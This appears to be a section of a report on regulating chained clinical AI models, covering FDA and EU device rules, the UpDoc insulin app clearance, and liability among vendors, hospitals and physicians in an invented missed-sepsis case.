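Many products combine device functions with other functions. Congress told the FDA not to regulate an exempt function just because it comes in the same product as a device, but allowed the agency to assess how the exempt function affects the device. Under FDA's *Multiple Function Device Products* (2020), the manufacturer assesses whether the unreviewed function affects the safety or effectiveness of the reviewed one and, if so, whether the effect could be harmful. The FDA suggests asking, for example, whether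 the unreviewed function supplies data for a critical calculation and whether the reviewed function relies on the unreviewed function's results.

The answer to both questions would be yes for most handoffs in a pipeline. If a company sold an exempt note summariser with a regulated sepsis alert that reads the summaries, it would have to consider what happens when a summary leaves out a fever. The FDA also specifically mentions risk controls, so an exempt validation model meant to catch the alert's mistakes would need the same analysis. The company has to document these assessments even when it finds no effect, and the FDA can ask to see them at an inspection.

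Regulators examine the benefits of an added function less closely than its harms. A company must submit evidence that the function improves the device only if it wants to claim the improvement on the label. It must still confirm that the device works safely if the added function fails. A vendor could therefore include a validation model that achieves very little, as long as the vendor makes no claims for it and the model does no harm.

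These rules apply to functions within a single product. Suppose a hospital instead buys a cleared screening model from one company and an exempt LLM assessment tool from another, then writes its own prompt for a general-purpose LLM to check the result. No manufacturer is responsible for the combination, so nobody has to carry out the impact assessment. The screening company tested its model with alerts going straight to staff. The assessment company tested its tool on ordinary patients, and its specificity may well drop when the patients have all been flagged by the screening model. The combination can therefore perform worse than either company expected, even if both comply with the rules.

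The hospital can also change the legal status of a tool it did not make. If it feeds the cleared score into the assessment tool in a way that the score's labelling doesn't cover, the tool loses one of the grounds for its exemption. FDA regulations do not require licensed practitioners to register as manufacturers if they make or alter devices solely for their own practice. It is unclear how far this protects a hospital system that connects several companies' models.

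Hospitals could close part of the gap themselves by working through the FDA's impact assessment questions for their own pipelines. That would take some days of skilled work for each combination of models, and again after each change.

### UpDoc, a cleared chain of an LLM and a fixed protocol

On 23 December 2025 the FDA (2025) cleared UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. Its maker is one of the companies building clinical agents for the ADVOCATE programme. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* reports that the company calls UpDoc the first FDA-cleared medical software with patient-facing LLMs. The LLM handles the conversation, and a fixed algorithm sets the doses.

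The FDA's record describes the system as follows:

1. A clinician sets the patient's plan in a web portal, including the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the rule for adjusting them and the blood sugar target.
2. The patient reports readings, meals, doses taken and symptoms by voice, chat or keypad. A connected glucose meter can also send readings directly.
3. A separate clinical service calculates the next dose from the clinician's rule. Unless the clinician decides otherwise, a single adjustment cannot exceed 20%.
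4. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the system locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

The lock is an example of a stage that stops when it has no rule to apply, whereas an LLM might generate an answer anyway. Repeated dose decreases also trigger a clinician review.

UpDoc took the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The comparison product was d-Nav, an insulin calculator that patients operate by keypad. UpDoc's maker ran no clinical study. It submitted software and cybersecurity tests, and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the product safely. The decision took 85 days. About 1,450 AI-enabled devices have been authorised, most of them through the 510(k) route, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

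The clearance makes sense if the LLM is only another way to enter a number. But an LLM can pass on the wrong number, and a fixed formula will then calculate the wrong dose. Suppose a plan averages three morning readings and aims for 80 to 130 mg/dL. A patient whose readings are all 118 is on target. If the software records one of them as 180, the average becomes about 139 and the plan may call for more insulin. The 20% limit would stop a 20-unit dose from rising above 24, which reduces the danger but does not remove it. The FDA's public documents do not report how often the voice interface records a wrong reading, and they do not use the words "language model".

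Device rules set strict terms for later changes. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc includes a predetermined change control plan, which lists changes the maker may make without a new submission, such as adding insulin products, languages and ways of entering data. Every change must leave the fixed dosing logic intact, and data imported from a new source must match manually entered values exactly.

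UpDoc shows that companies can reach the market fairly quickly if they restrict the LLM to collecting or extracting information and leave the decision to rules that a clinician wrote. COMPOSER-LLM divides the work similarly but would be a harder case, because its calculator determines which septic patients staff are alerted to and no clinician sets that rule for each patient.

### The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026

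The FDA has not yet said how it would judge a chain in which an LLM has more influence. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with 26 questions and a comment deadline of 19 October. The paper is not guidance, proposes no policy and leaves open whether the agency has the legal authority to implement the ideas in it.

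The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI medical devices centres on a grid for judging risk. One axis is how independently a function acts, from giving information, through directing someone's action and acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The other is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low on the grid. Advising a patient with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department is high, even though the software takes no action itself. Among functions that act alone, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is lower than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

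The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), adding "talk to your doctor" may not make an instruction any less directive. For software that decides whether a patient needs more care, the agency is considering the harm from referring too few patients and from referring too many.

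The grid classifies a pipeline's alerts better than its dismissals. A sepsis alert directs a nurse to act, and a wrong alert has moderate consequences because a clinician examines the patient next. When the software dismisses a patient, nothing visibly happens, but it has decided, with nobody checking, that the patient needs no further attention. In practice, that decision belongs at the autonomous end of the grid, with severe consequences. The FDA's interest in patients who get too little care suggests that it could take this view, but a company would have a strong incentive to describe its screening model as a source of information.

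Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) identifies larger gaps. The grid does not help a developer decide whether a function is a device, how much evidence each region calls for, or how the regions correspond to the three existing device classes. Formal policy could be months or years away. Until then, individual decisions such as the UpDoc clearance will probably serve as the working rules. The same happened with change control plans, which the FDA began accepting in 2020, years before Congress authorised them.

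The FDA is considering a testing approach modelled on how doctors qualify. It would evaluate "the final user-facing device, as configured and intended to be deployed", and not the underlying model alone. For a pipeline sold as one product, that would mean an end-to-end test. The first stage would be benchmarks of ten abilities, including recognising emergencies, admitting uncertainty, giving consistent answers when asked repeatedly and pausing for a person before an irreversible step. None of the ten, as Innolitics lists them, concerns whether two models in one product make the same mistakes.

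Clinical confirmation would follow, with five options of increasing rigour: a test on past patients' data, a silent trial, interviews with trained actors, clinicians' judgements of real cases, and a prospective study. The FDA does not expect every device to need a prospective study. Graders, whether experts or LLMs, would have to be independent of both the company and the developer of the underlying model. Because this rule concerns ownership, a grader from another company could satisfy it and still make the same errors as the device.

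### Less proof before release, more checking after it

The most disputed question the FDA raises is whether it should accept more uncertainty about a device before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Manufacturers could repeat the benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review samples of real cases, and watch for gradual decline in performance.

Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, argues strongly for relying less on studies before release and more on monitoring afterwards, a system that would bring it work. It planned to file a comment. It argues that a study before release measures one version of a model on one group of patients, months before launch, and that the cost can bankrupt a company that has no revenue yet. It adds that monitoring can catch failures that no earlier study could have predicted. In November 2024, Innolitics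 proposed a version of this system to an FDA advisory committee, in which software would compare a device's answers with test data every night.

Lawyers and regulatory experts have been more doubtful that the FDA will act on its monitoring ideas. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that existing FDA guidance already allows data collected after release to fill gaps in the evidence, but that the agency has been reluctant to use this option. Lenz adds that the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers. The quality rules for manufacturers require new tests when a company changes a design, but a generative model's performance can drift without any deliberate change. Lenz also thinks the FDA should first have explained how a company should specify what a device with variable outputs must do, since the criteria for passing any test depend on that specification.

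For a pipeline, whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the stage. Monitoring works well for false alarms but is slow to detect missed patients. Suppose the running example's 10,000 patients arrive every month, and an update lowers the pipeline's sensitivity from 73% to 60%. It now misses 80 patients a month instead of 55. If clinicians review a random 5% of all records, they will find about four missed patients a month instead of about three. The difference would stand out from chance after roughly seven months, when they would have found about 28 missed patients instead of 19. By then, about 175 more patients would have gone without a timely alert because of the update. Reviewing only the cases that produced an alert would never reveal the additional missed patients.

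Repeating the benchmarks is much faster. On a fixed set of 200 past patients with the condition, the old version would find about 145 and the new one 120, and the company would know within a day. This comparison helps only if the test set still resembles current patients, so a fair trade would need both, and solid evidence before release of how many patients the screening stage misses.

### Supervisory agents, vendor updates and agents that act

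The FDA also asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring, while recognising that those agents would need to be evaluated too. ADVOCATE's supervisory agent will be an early test of the idea. In a pipeline, a validation model might both check each case before the alert goes out and report on the assessment model's performance over time. Any errors it shared with the assessment model would then undermine both the check and the report.

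The FDA suggests repeating benchmark tests after each vendor update to the underlying LLM, using the results from before release as a baseline. A change control plan could cover some updates, but a company has to describe the planned changes in advance, which it can hardly do for another firm's next model. UpDoc's plan avoids this problem by requiring that the dosing logic never change.

As a partial remedy, the FDA proposes that LLM developers voluntarily file confidential information about their models, such as training data sources and known failures, along with promises to announce updates. Device companies could refer to the file without seeing its contents. Filing would not mean the model was approved for any medical use, and the FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose".

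For agents that plan and carry out several steps, the FDA asks how their autonomy, their use of other software, the degree of human oversight and chains of related actions should affect the standard they have to meet. It says some agents fall outside its powers, such as those that only coordinate care or write documentation. These agents can still affect a pipeline in which every model is a regulated device. An unregulated AI scribe may write the note that the assessment model reads, and an unsupported diagnosis in that note can carry over into the assessment model's output, as happened in Liu and colleagues' experiment. The FDA could examine this effect if one company sold both tools as a single product, but a hospital that bought them separately would have to look for the problem itself.

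### The European Union

European law has no equivalent of the US exemption. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is a device, even if a clinician can check every step. A provision called Rule 11 then sets its class by the harm that a decision could cause:

| Possible effect of the decision | Class |
|---|---|
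| Death or irreversible deterioration | III |
| Serious deterioration or surgery | IIb |
| Other decisions about diagnosis or treatment | IIa |

An independent organisation called a notified body has to assess any device in class IIa or higher before it is sold. The diabetes pipeline, which might largely fall outside device regulation in the United States, would therefore need an outside assessment in Europe. A sepsis alert could be in class IIb or III, because a missed case can be fatal.

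Under the regulation, a company that packages several approved devices for sale as a system must also verify that they are compatible and declare that it has done so. If it includes an unapproved device, or combines devices in a way that does not fit their original purposes, the system counts as a new device and needs its own assessment. A hospital that connects tools for its own patients is not selling a system, but if the combination amounts to a new device, the rules for devices made in-house apply. The hospital then needs a quality system and has to justify why no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs. These requirements are stricter than the FDA's for a hospital in this position, though hospitals may not realise that connecting two products could count as making a new device.

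The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, adds a second set of duties. An AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is "high-risk" under the Act if the device needs assessment by a notified body. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. In the United States, software can fall outside device regulation if a clinician is able to review its recommendations, whereas the EU requires regulated systems to make such review possible.

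Article 14 would affect a tiered pipeline mainly through the cases the pipeline dismisses, because physicians can override an alert but not a dismissal they never see. A hospital could argue that staff still examine every patient in an emergency department. In diabetes screening, an unflagged patient may not see a clinician for a year, so a provider would probably have to add a safeguard, such as a list of dismissed patients that clinicians can sample.

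Article 25 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, the company that builds it, to agree in writing with its component suppliers on the information and technical access it needs. This includes the supplier of a general-purpose LLM. The Act thus requires some of what the FDA would leave to a voluntary file. A hospital normally has the lighter duties of a "deployer". It must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. But it takes on the provider's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, or changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. Using a general LLM as a validation model for sepsis alerts could well be such a change, because the LLM's developer did not intend it for that.

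These high-risk duties do not apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws, including medical devices, and gives their makers a year more than the original Act did. The Medical Device Regulation still applies in full, so the delay affects the additional duties on oversight, logs and suppliers but not the need for a notified body.

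The earlier deadline of December 2027 may still matter to some hospitals, because it applies to systems for triaging emergency patients, which the Act separately lists as high-risk. A model that determines which emergency patients get further attention could arguably fall under both headings, so a company selling one would be unwise to count on the extra eight months.

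## Who is responsible when a pipeline harms a patient

Device rules determine what a company must show before it sells a model, but compensation for a patient harmed by the model depends on liability law. Liability law differs between US states and between European countries, although the EU has common rules for defective products.

### One missed case, five parties

In an invented case, a man of 66 arrives at an emergency department weak and feverish after two days of vomiting. The hospital built its pipeline from three companies' models. Company A's screening model scores him 0.58, above the hospital's threshold of 0.50. Under A's instructions, a nurse would then get an alert. The hospital instead sends such patients to company B's LLM, which reads the notes and gives a score of 0.35. The hospital alerts staff only if B's score is 0.40 or above, so it sends no alert. Company C's validation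 model checks only the cases that B's model forwards, so it never runs. The physician, who has seen no alert, treats the man for dehydration and sends him home. He dies of septic shock two days later.

Two earlier changes contributed. In March the hospital raised the threshold for B's score from 0.30 to 0.40 because nurses complained of false alarms. In May B updated its LLM, and the old version would have given this patient a score of 0.45.

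| | Old LLM (0.45) | Updated LLM (0.35) |
|---|---|---|
| Old threshold (0.30) | Alert | Alert |
| New threshold (0.40) | Alert | No alert |

Neither the update nor the threshold change alone would have harmed this man, so the hospital can rightly blame the update and B can rightly blame the threshold.

| Party | What it did | What it knew or could have found out | What it could have done | Records that would show this |
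|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | Flagged him | How its model performs when flags go straight to staff | Warn against placing another model in between | The score, the instructions for use |
| Company B | Updated its LLM | That the new version scores some patients lower | Tell the hospital to reset its threshold | Both versions' scores on the same patients, the update notice |
| Company C | Nothing, since its model never ran | That the hospital's settings showed it only alerts | Recommend checking dismissed cases too | The settings, the sales correspondence |
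| Hospital | Connected the models and raised the threshold | How many septic patients each threshold misses | Retest the whole chain after each change | Committee minutes, test results, audits |
| Physician | Diagnosed dehydration | The man's symptoms and vital signs | Order blood tests | The notes, and a log of what the screen displayed |

The old LLM's score of 0.45 would be the hardest evidence to get, because that version was never run on this man's notes. If B ran it on its own servers and has since retired it, nobody can produce the score.

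### Malpractice

In a malpractice claim, the family must show that the physician was less careful than a reasonable physician in the same field, and that this caused the death. If the chart showed a fever, a fast pulse and low blood pressure, the physician should probably have suspected sepsis with or without software. If the signs were faint, the case may depend on whether the physician could reasonably rely on the lack of an alert, which the law has not settled. A hospital memo warning staff that the pipeline misses a quarter of septic patients would strengthen the hospital's defense and weaken the physician's.

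Chaining models adds a legal risk for the physician. A's score of 0.58 may be in the record even though no one drew the physician's attention to it, and the family's lawyer could present it as a warning the physician ignored. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who disagree with AI are more likely to lose a malpractice suit, but this physician did not know there was anything to disagree with.

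### Hospital negligence

A hospital can be liable for its employees' mistakes and for its own. Many US emergency physicians work for outside staffing companies, which complicates claims based on employees' mistakes. Liability for the hospital's own mistakes covers how it chooses and maintains equipment, and here it would cover the decisions to connect three models and raise a threshold.

Every threshold misses some patients, so one death doesn't prove that choosing 0.40 was careless. Suppose the March change removed 60 false alarms a month, which saved ten hours of staff time, and missed four more septic patients. Those figures would look bad in court. But if nurses had begun to ignore the alerts, sending fewer might have led to more treatment overall. The hospital could defend its choice on that basis if it had recorded how nurses responded before and after the change. It could also argue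 that it tested 0.40 on the old LLM and that B's update changed what that threshold meant. B would answer that the hospital should have tested again.

Auditing the patients a pipeline dismissed carries a legal risk for the hospital, because it creates evidence that the hospital knew how many cases it was missing. Many US states keep hospitals' internal quality reviews out of malpractice trials, partly so that hospitals will look for their own mistakes. The same protection may prevent a harmed patient's family from learning what an audit found.

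### Product liability

In a product liability claim, the family sues the maker and has to prove a defect in the product's design, manufacture or warnings. US courts have disagreed about whether software is a product at all. FDA clearance through the 510(k) route, which UpDoc used, generally doesn't block such a claim, but full premarket approval of a high-risk device often does.

In the invented case, no single part is clearly defective. A's model flagged the man, and C's never ran. B's update may have been an improvement. Suppose the old version found 85 of 100 septic patients and the new one finds 88, picking up eight that the old one missed but missing five that it found. The man was one of the five. A court that judged the design as a whole might well find nothing wrong with it. The family probably has a better argument about warnings, because B changed its scores without telling a customer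 who relied on a fixed threshold.

The family must also prove causation, usually by showing that better care or a better product would more likely than not have prevented the death. Suppose prompt antibiotics would have saved 70% of the patients who die this way. A claim that the physician should have prescribed antibiotics then meets the standard. A claim against B also depends on whether staff would have acted on an alert. If they act on 60% of such alerts, the chance that an alert would have saved the patient is 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%, and the claim fails. Some US states avoid this all-or-nothing result by compensating families for the lost chance of survival.

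Courts seldom multiply probabilities like this. A jury would more likely hear the physician testify about how they would have responded to an alert. The physician has a reason to say they would have acted on it, because that makes the missing alert the cause of the death.

### The dispute over developers

The parties who would be defendants in such a case have been arguing before the FDA about who should be responsible for AI. RAPS, the professional society for regulatory specialists, reports in *GenAI* that the agency received more than 500 comments on its August 2026 discussion paper. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that healthcare provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of their tools, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them.

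The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, argues that accountability should fall on whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm, according to Tanner (2026) in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*. On 29 October the AMA published a framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, adds that the framework targets vendors' indemnification clauses, which can make one party to a contract pay for another's losses.

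*Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the AMA went further in November, calling for federal and state laws to shield physicians who use an AI product as intended if it injures a patient. The AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations. If a hospital, insurer or vendor requires a particular tool, the AMA wants that organisation to be responsible for the tool's errors.

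The American Hospital Association made a similar case in an earlier FDA consultation, asking for standards for evaluating AI devices after deployment that would apply to vendors and developers (AHA, 2025). It warned that small and rural hospitals may lack the staff to monitor AI themselves, MedTech Dive reports.

Industry mostly argues that the existing rules are enough. AdvaMed (2024), the device makers' association, holds that the FDA's current framework can ensure AI devices are safe and effective. In the earlier consultation, the Medical Device Manufacturers Association argued that locked models, which don't change on their own, may need no special monitoring after release. That argument is weak when models are chained, because moving the screening threshold can make even a locked assessment model perform worse.

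In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, asks the FDA to judge risk partly by whether a qualified person reviews an output before anyone acts on it. That is reasonable for alerts, but no one reviews the cases a pipeline dismisses. The Chamber also wants the FDA to count the harm of failing to send patients for care. It warns that sharp lines between risk categories would lead manufacturers to design around the lines instead of the risks.

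*ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026) describes comments from the telehealth industry's lobbying group, which supports manufacturer accountability. The group wants the FDA to compare a device with the care patients would realistically get without it, which in some rural areas means waiting months. This standard is fair, but it doesn't always favour the software. For the man in the example, the realistic alternative to the full chain was to send A's alert straight to a nurse.

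The AMA's principle is sound, but it doesn't always make the developer responsible. B was best placed to notice that its scores had shifted, but only the hospital could see all the stages together, and it chose the threshold. The provider groups therefore have a strong case when one company sells a finished pipeline or changes a model after the sale, and a weaker one when the hospital assembles the pipeline itself. A hospital without the staff to test a combination of models would do better to buy all the stages from one company that takes responsibility for the whole pipeline.

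The FDA can require makers to monitor their devices and report injuries, and a company that neglected those duties would be easier to sue, but courts and state legislatures decide who pays. The FDA's advisers were divided in November 2024, and RAPS reports that some doubted whether the agency should get involved, because it does not regulate the practice of medicine.

### What a signature can carry

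Many proposals for clinical AI require a clinician to approve the output. *AI in clinical documentation* (Castro, 2026) describes a physician who signs a note that an AI assistant drafted, beside an alert from one algorithm and a suggestion from another. He agrees with most of the note but wrote little of it, and if the patient deteriorates that night, the reasoning is recorded under his name. Medical Economics' *Are physicians responsible for AI errors?* (2025) reports on a study that calls this a "no-win" position, because physicians are held responsible for decisions they may not fully understand.

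The objection is that the signature shifts blame to the clinician without giving them the means to prevent the error. Whether it does depends on the review. A physician who has barely a minute per alert, and is as prone to automation bias as those in the experiments, has little chance of finding a mistake. In the invented case, the physician signed the discharge, but nobody asked them to approve the pipeline's dismissal, so the signature didn't cover it.

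The argument for physician authority is that someone must have the final say over a patient's care. A physician, unlike a vendor, can examine the patient, weigh a model's output against what the family says, and stop a treatment that is going wrong. If authority were spread across five parties, each could assume that another was checking. The AMA takes this view, and in June 2026 it adopted policies stating that AI should assist physicians and remain under their oversight.

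The two positions are compatible if authority over treatment is separate from liability for every error. The physician can make the final decision on antibiotics while the hospital or vendor pays for an error that no careful physician could have caught with the information and time available. Malpractice law already allows this in principle, because the standard is what a reasonable colleague would have done in the same circumstances. In practice, a family can easily name the physician but may never learn which company supplied the second model. Tanner quotes Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, as saying that in most US states healthcare providers remain liable when they use an AI tool.

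The AMA's proposed liability shield protects physicians who use a product as intended, but the vendor writes the instructions. A vendor could tell users to verify every output independently against the full record, which hardly any physician would have time to do, so the protection would rarely apply. A law could close this gap by basing protection on whether the physician did the review that the hospital gave them time and access to do. Removing physicians' liability altogether would be a mistake because it would remove a reason to review carefully.

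### The EU's new product rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, would make the family's claim against the companies easier. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that companies put on the market after that date. Under the 1985 directive it replaces, lawyers disputed whether software was a product. The new directive defines software as a product, including AI systems and software that runs on a vendor's servers, but excludes free open-source software developed outside a business. Developers are liable for defects even if they were not careless.

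A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. The directive removes this defence if the defect comes from a software update under the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. B therefore could not rely on tests of the version it first sold. It also could not reduce what it owes the family by pointing to the hospital's threshold. If several companies are liable for the same harm, the family can claim the full amount from any of them.

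The family would still have to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but with more help. Once they present enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the company fails to disclose that evidence
- the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm
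- an obvious malfunction during normal use caused the harm

If the technology is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult, the family need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A model that is disclosed to miss 15% of septic patients may still be that safe, so a missed patient is not proof of a defect. B's log of scores before and after the update would be much stronger evidence of a defect than the death.

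The directive covers manufacturers, so national law still governs claims about the hospital's threshold and the physician's care. But anyone who substantially modifies a product and puts it into service can count as its manufacturer. A family could argue that the hospital did this when it rerouted A's flags, though the outcome is uncertain. Older products stay under the 1985 rules unless a substantial change makes them new, so for some years one pipeline could contain models under both sets of rules.

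### What contracts and logs can settle in advance

In the invented case, most of the argument is about facts that the parties could have recorded and duties they could have assigned. A contract can't take away the patient's claim, and the EU directive expressly forbids companies to try, but it can determine who pays in the end. The terms that would have mattered most are these:

- **Updates.** The vendor gives notice, supplies both versions' scores on the hospital's own test patients, and keeps the old version in working order for an agreed period.
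- **Thresholds.** The hospital records who chose each one, on what evidence, and which model version it belongs to. An update suspends the old threshold until someone has retested it.
- **Dismissed patients.** One named party audits them and sends the results to the others.
- **Costs.** Each party pays for errors in what it controls, and the vendor carries enough insurance to do so. Doctronic, which renews prescriptions in Utah, already has malpractice insurance, and Anderson sees this as a sign that technology companies may accept shared liability.

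Large hospitals can negotiate such terms more easily than small ones, which is a practical reason for the AMA's call for legislation.

The logs described earlier are useful only if the hospital keeps them until the deadline for a lawsuit has passed. Under the revised directive, a family has three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and the company responsible, up to a general limit of ten years after the product went on the market. Many US states allow about two years for malpractice claims, and longer for children. A hospital that kept its logs only for the AI Act's six-month minimum might be unable to show which model dismissed the man. Hospitals should also keep their own copies of every vendor's outputs, since a vendor's records may be lost if it closes.
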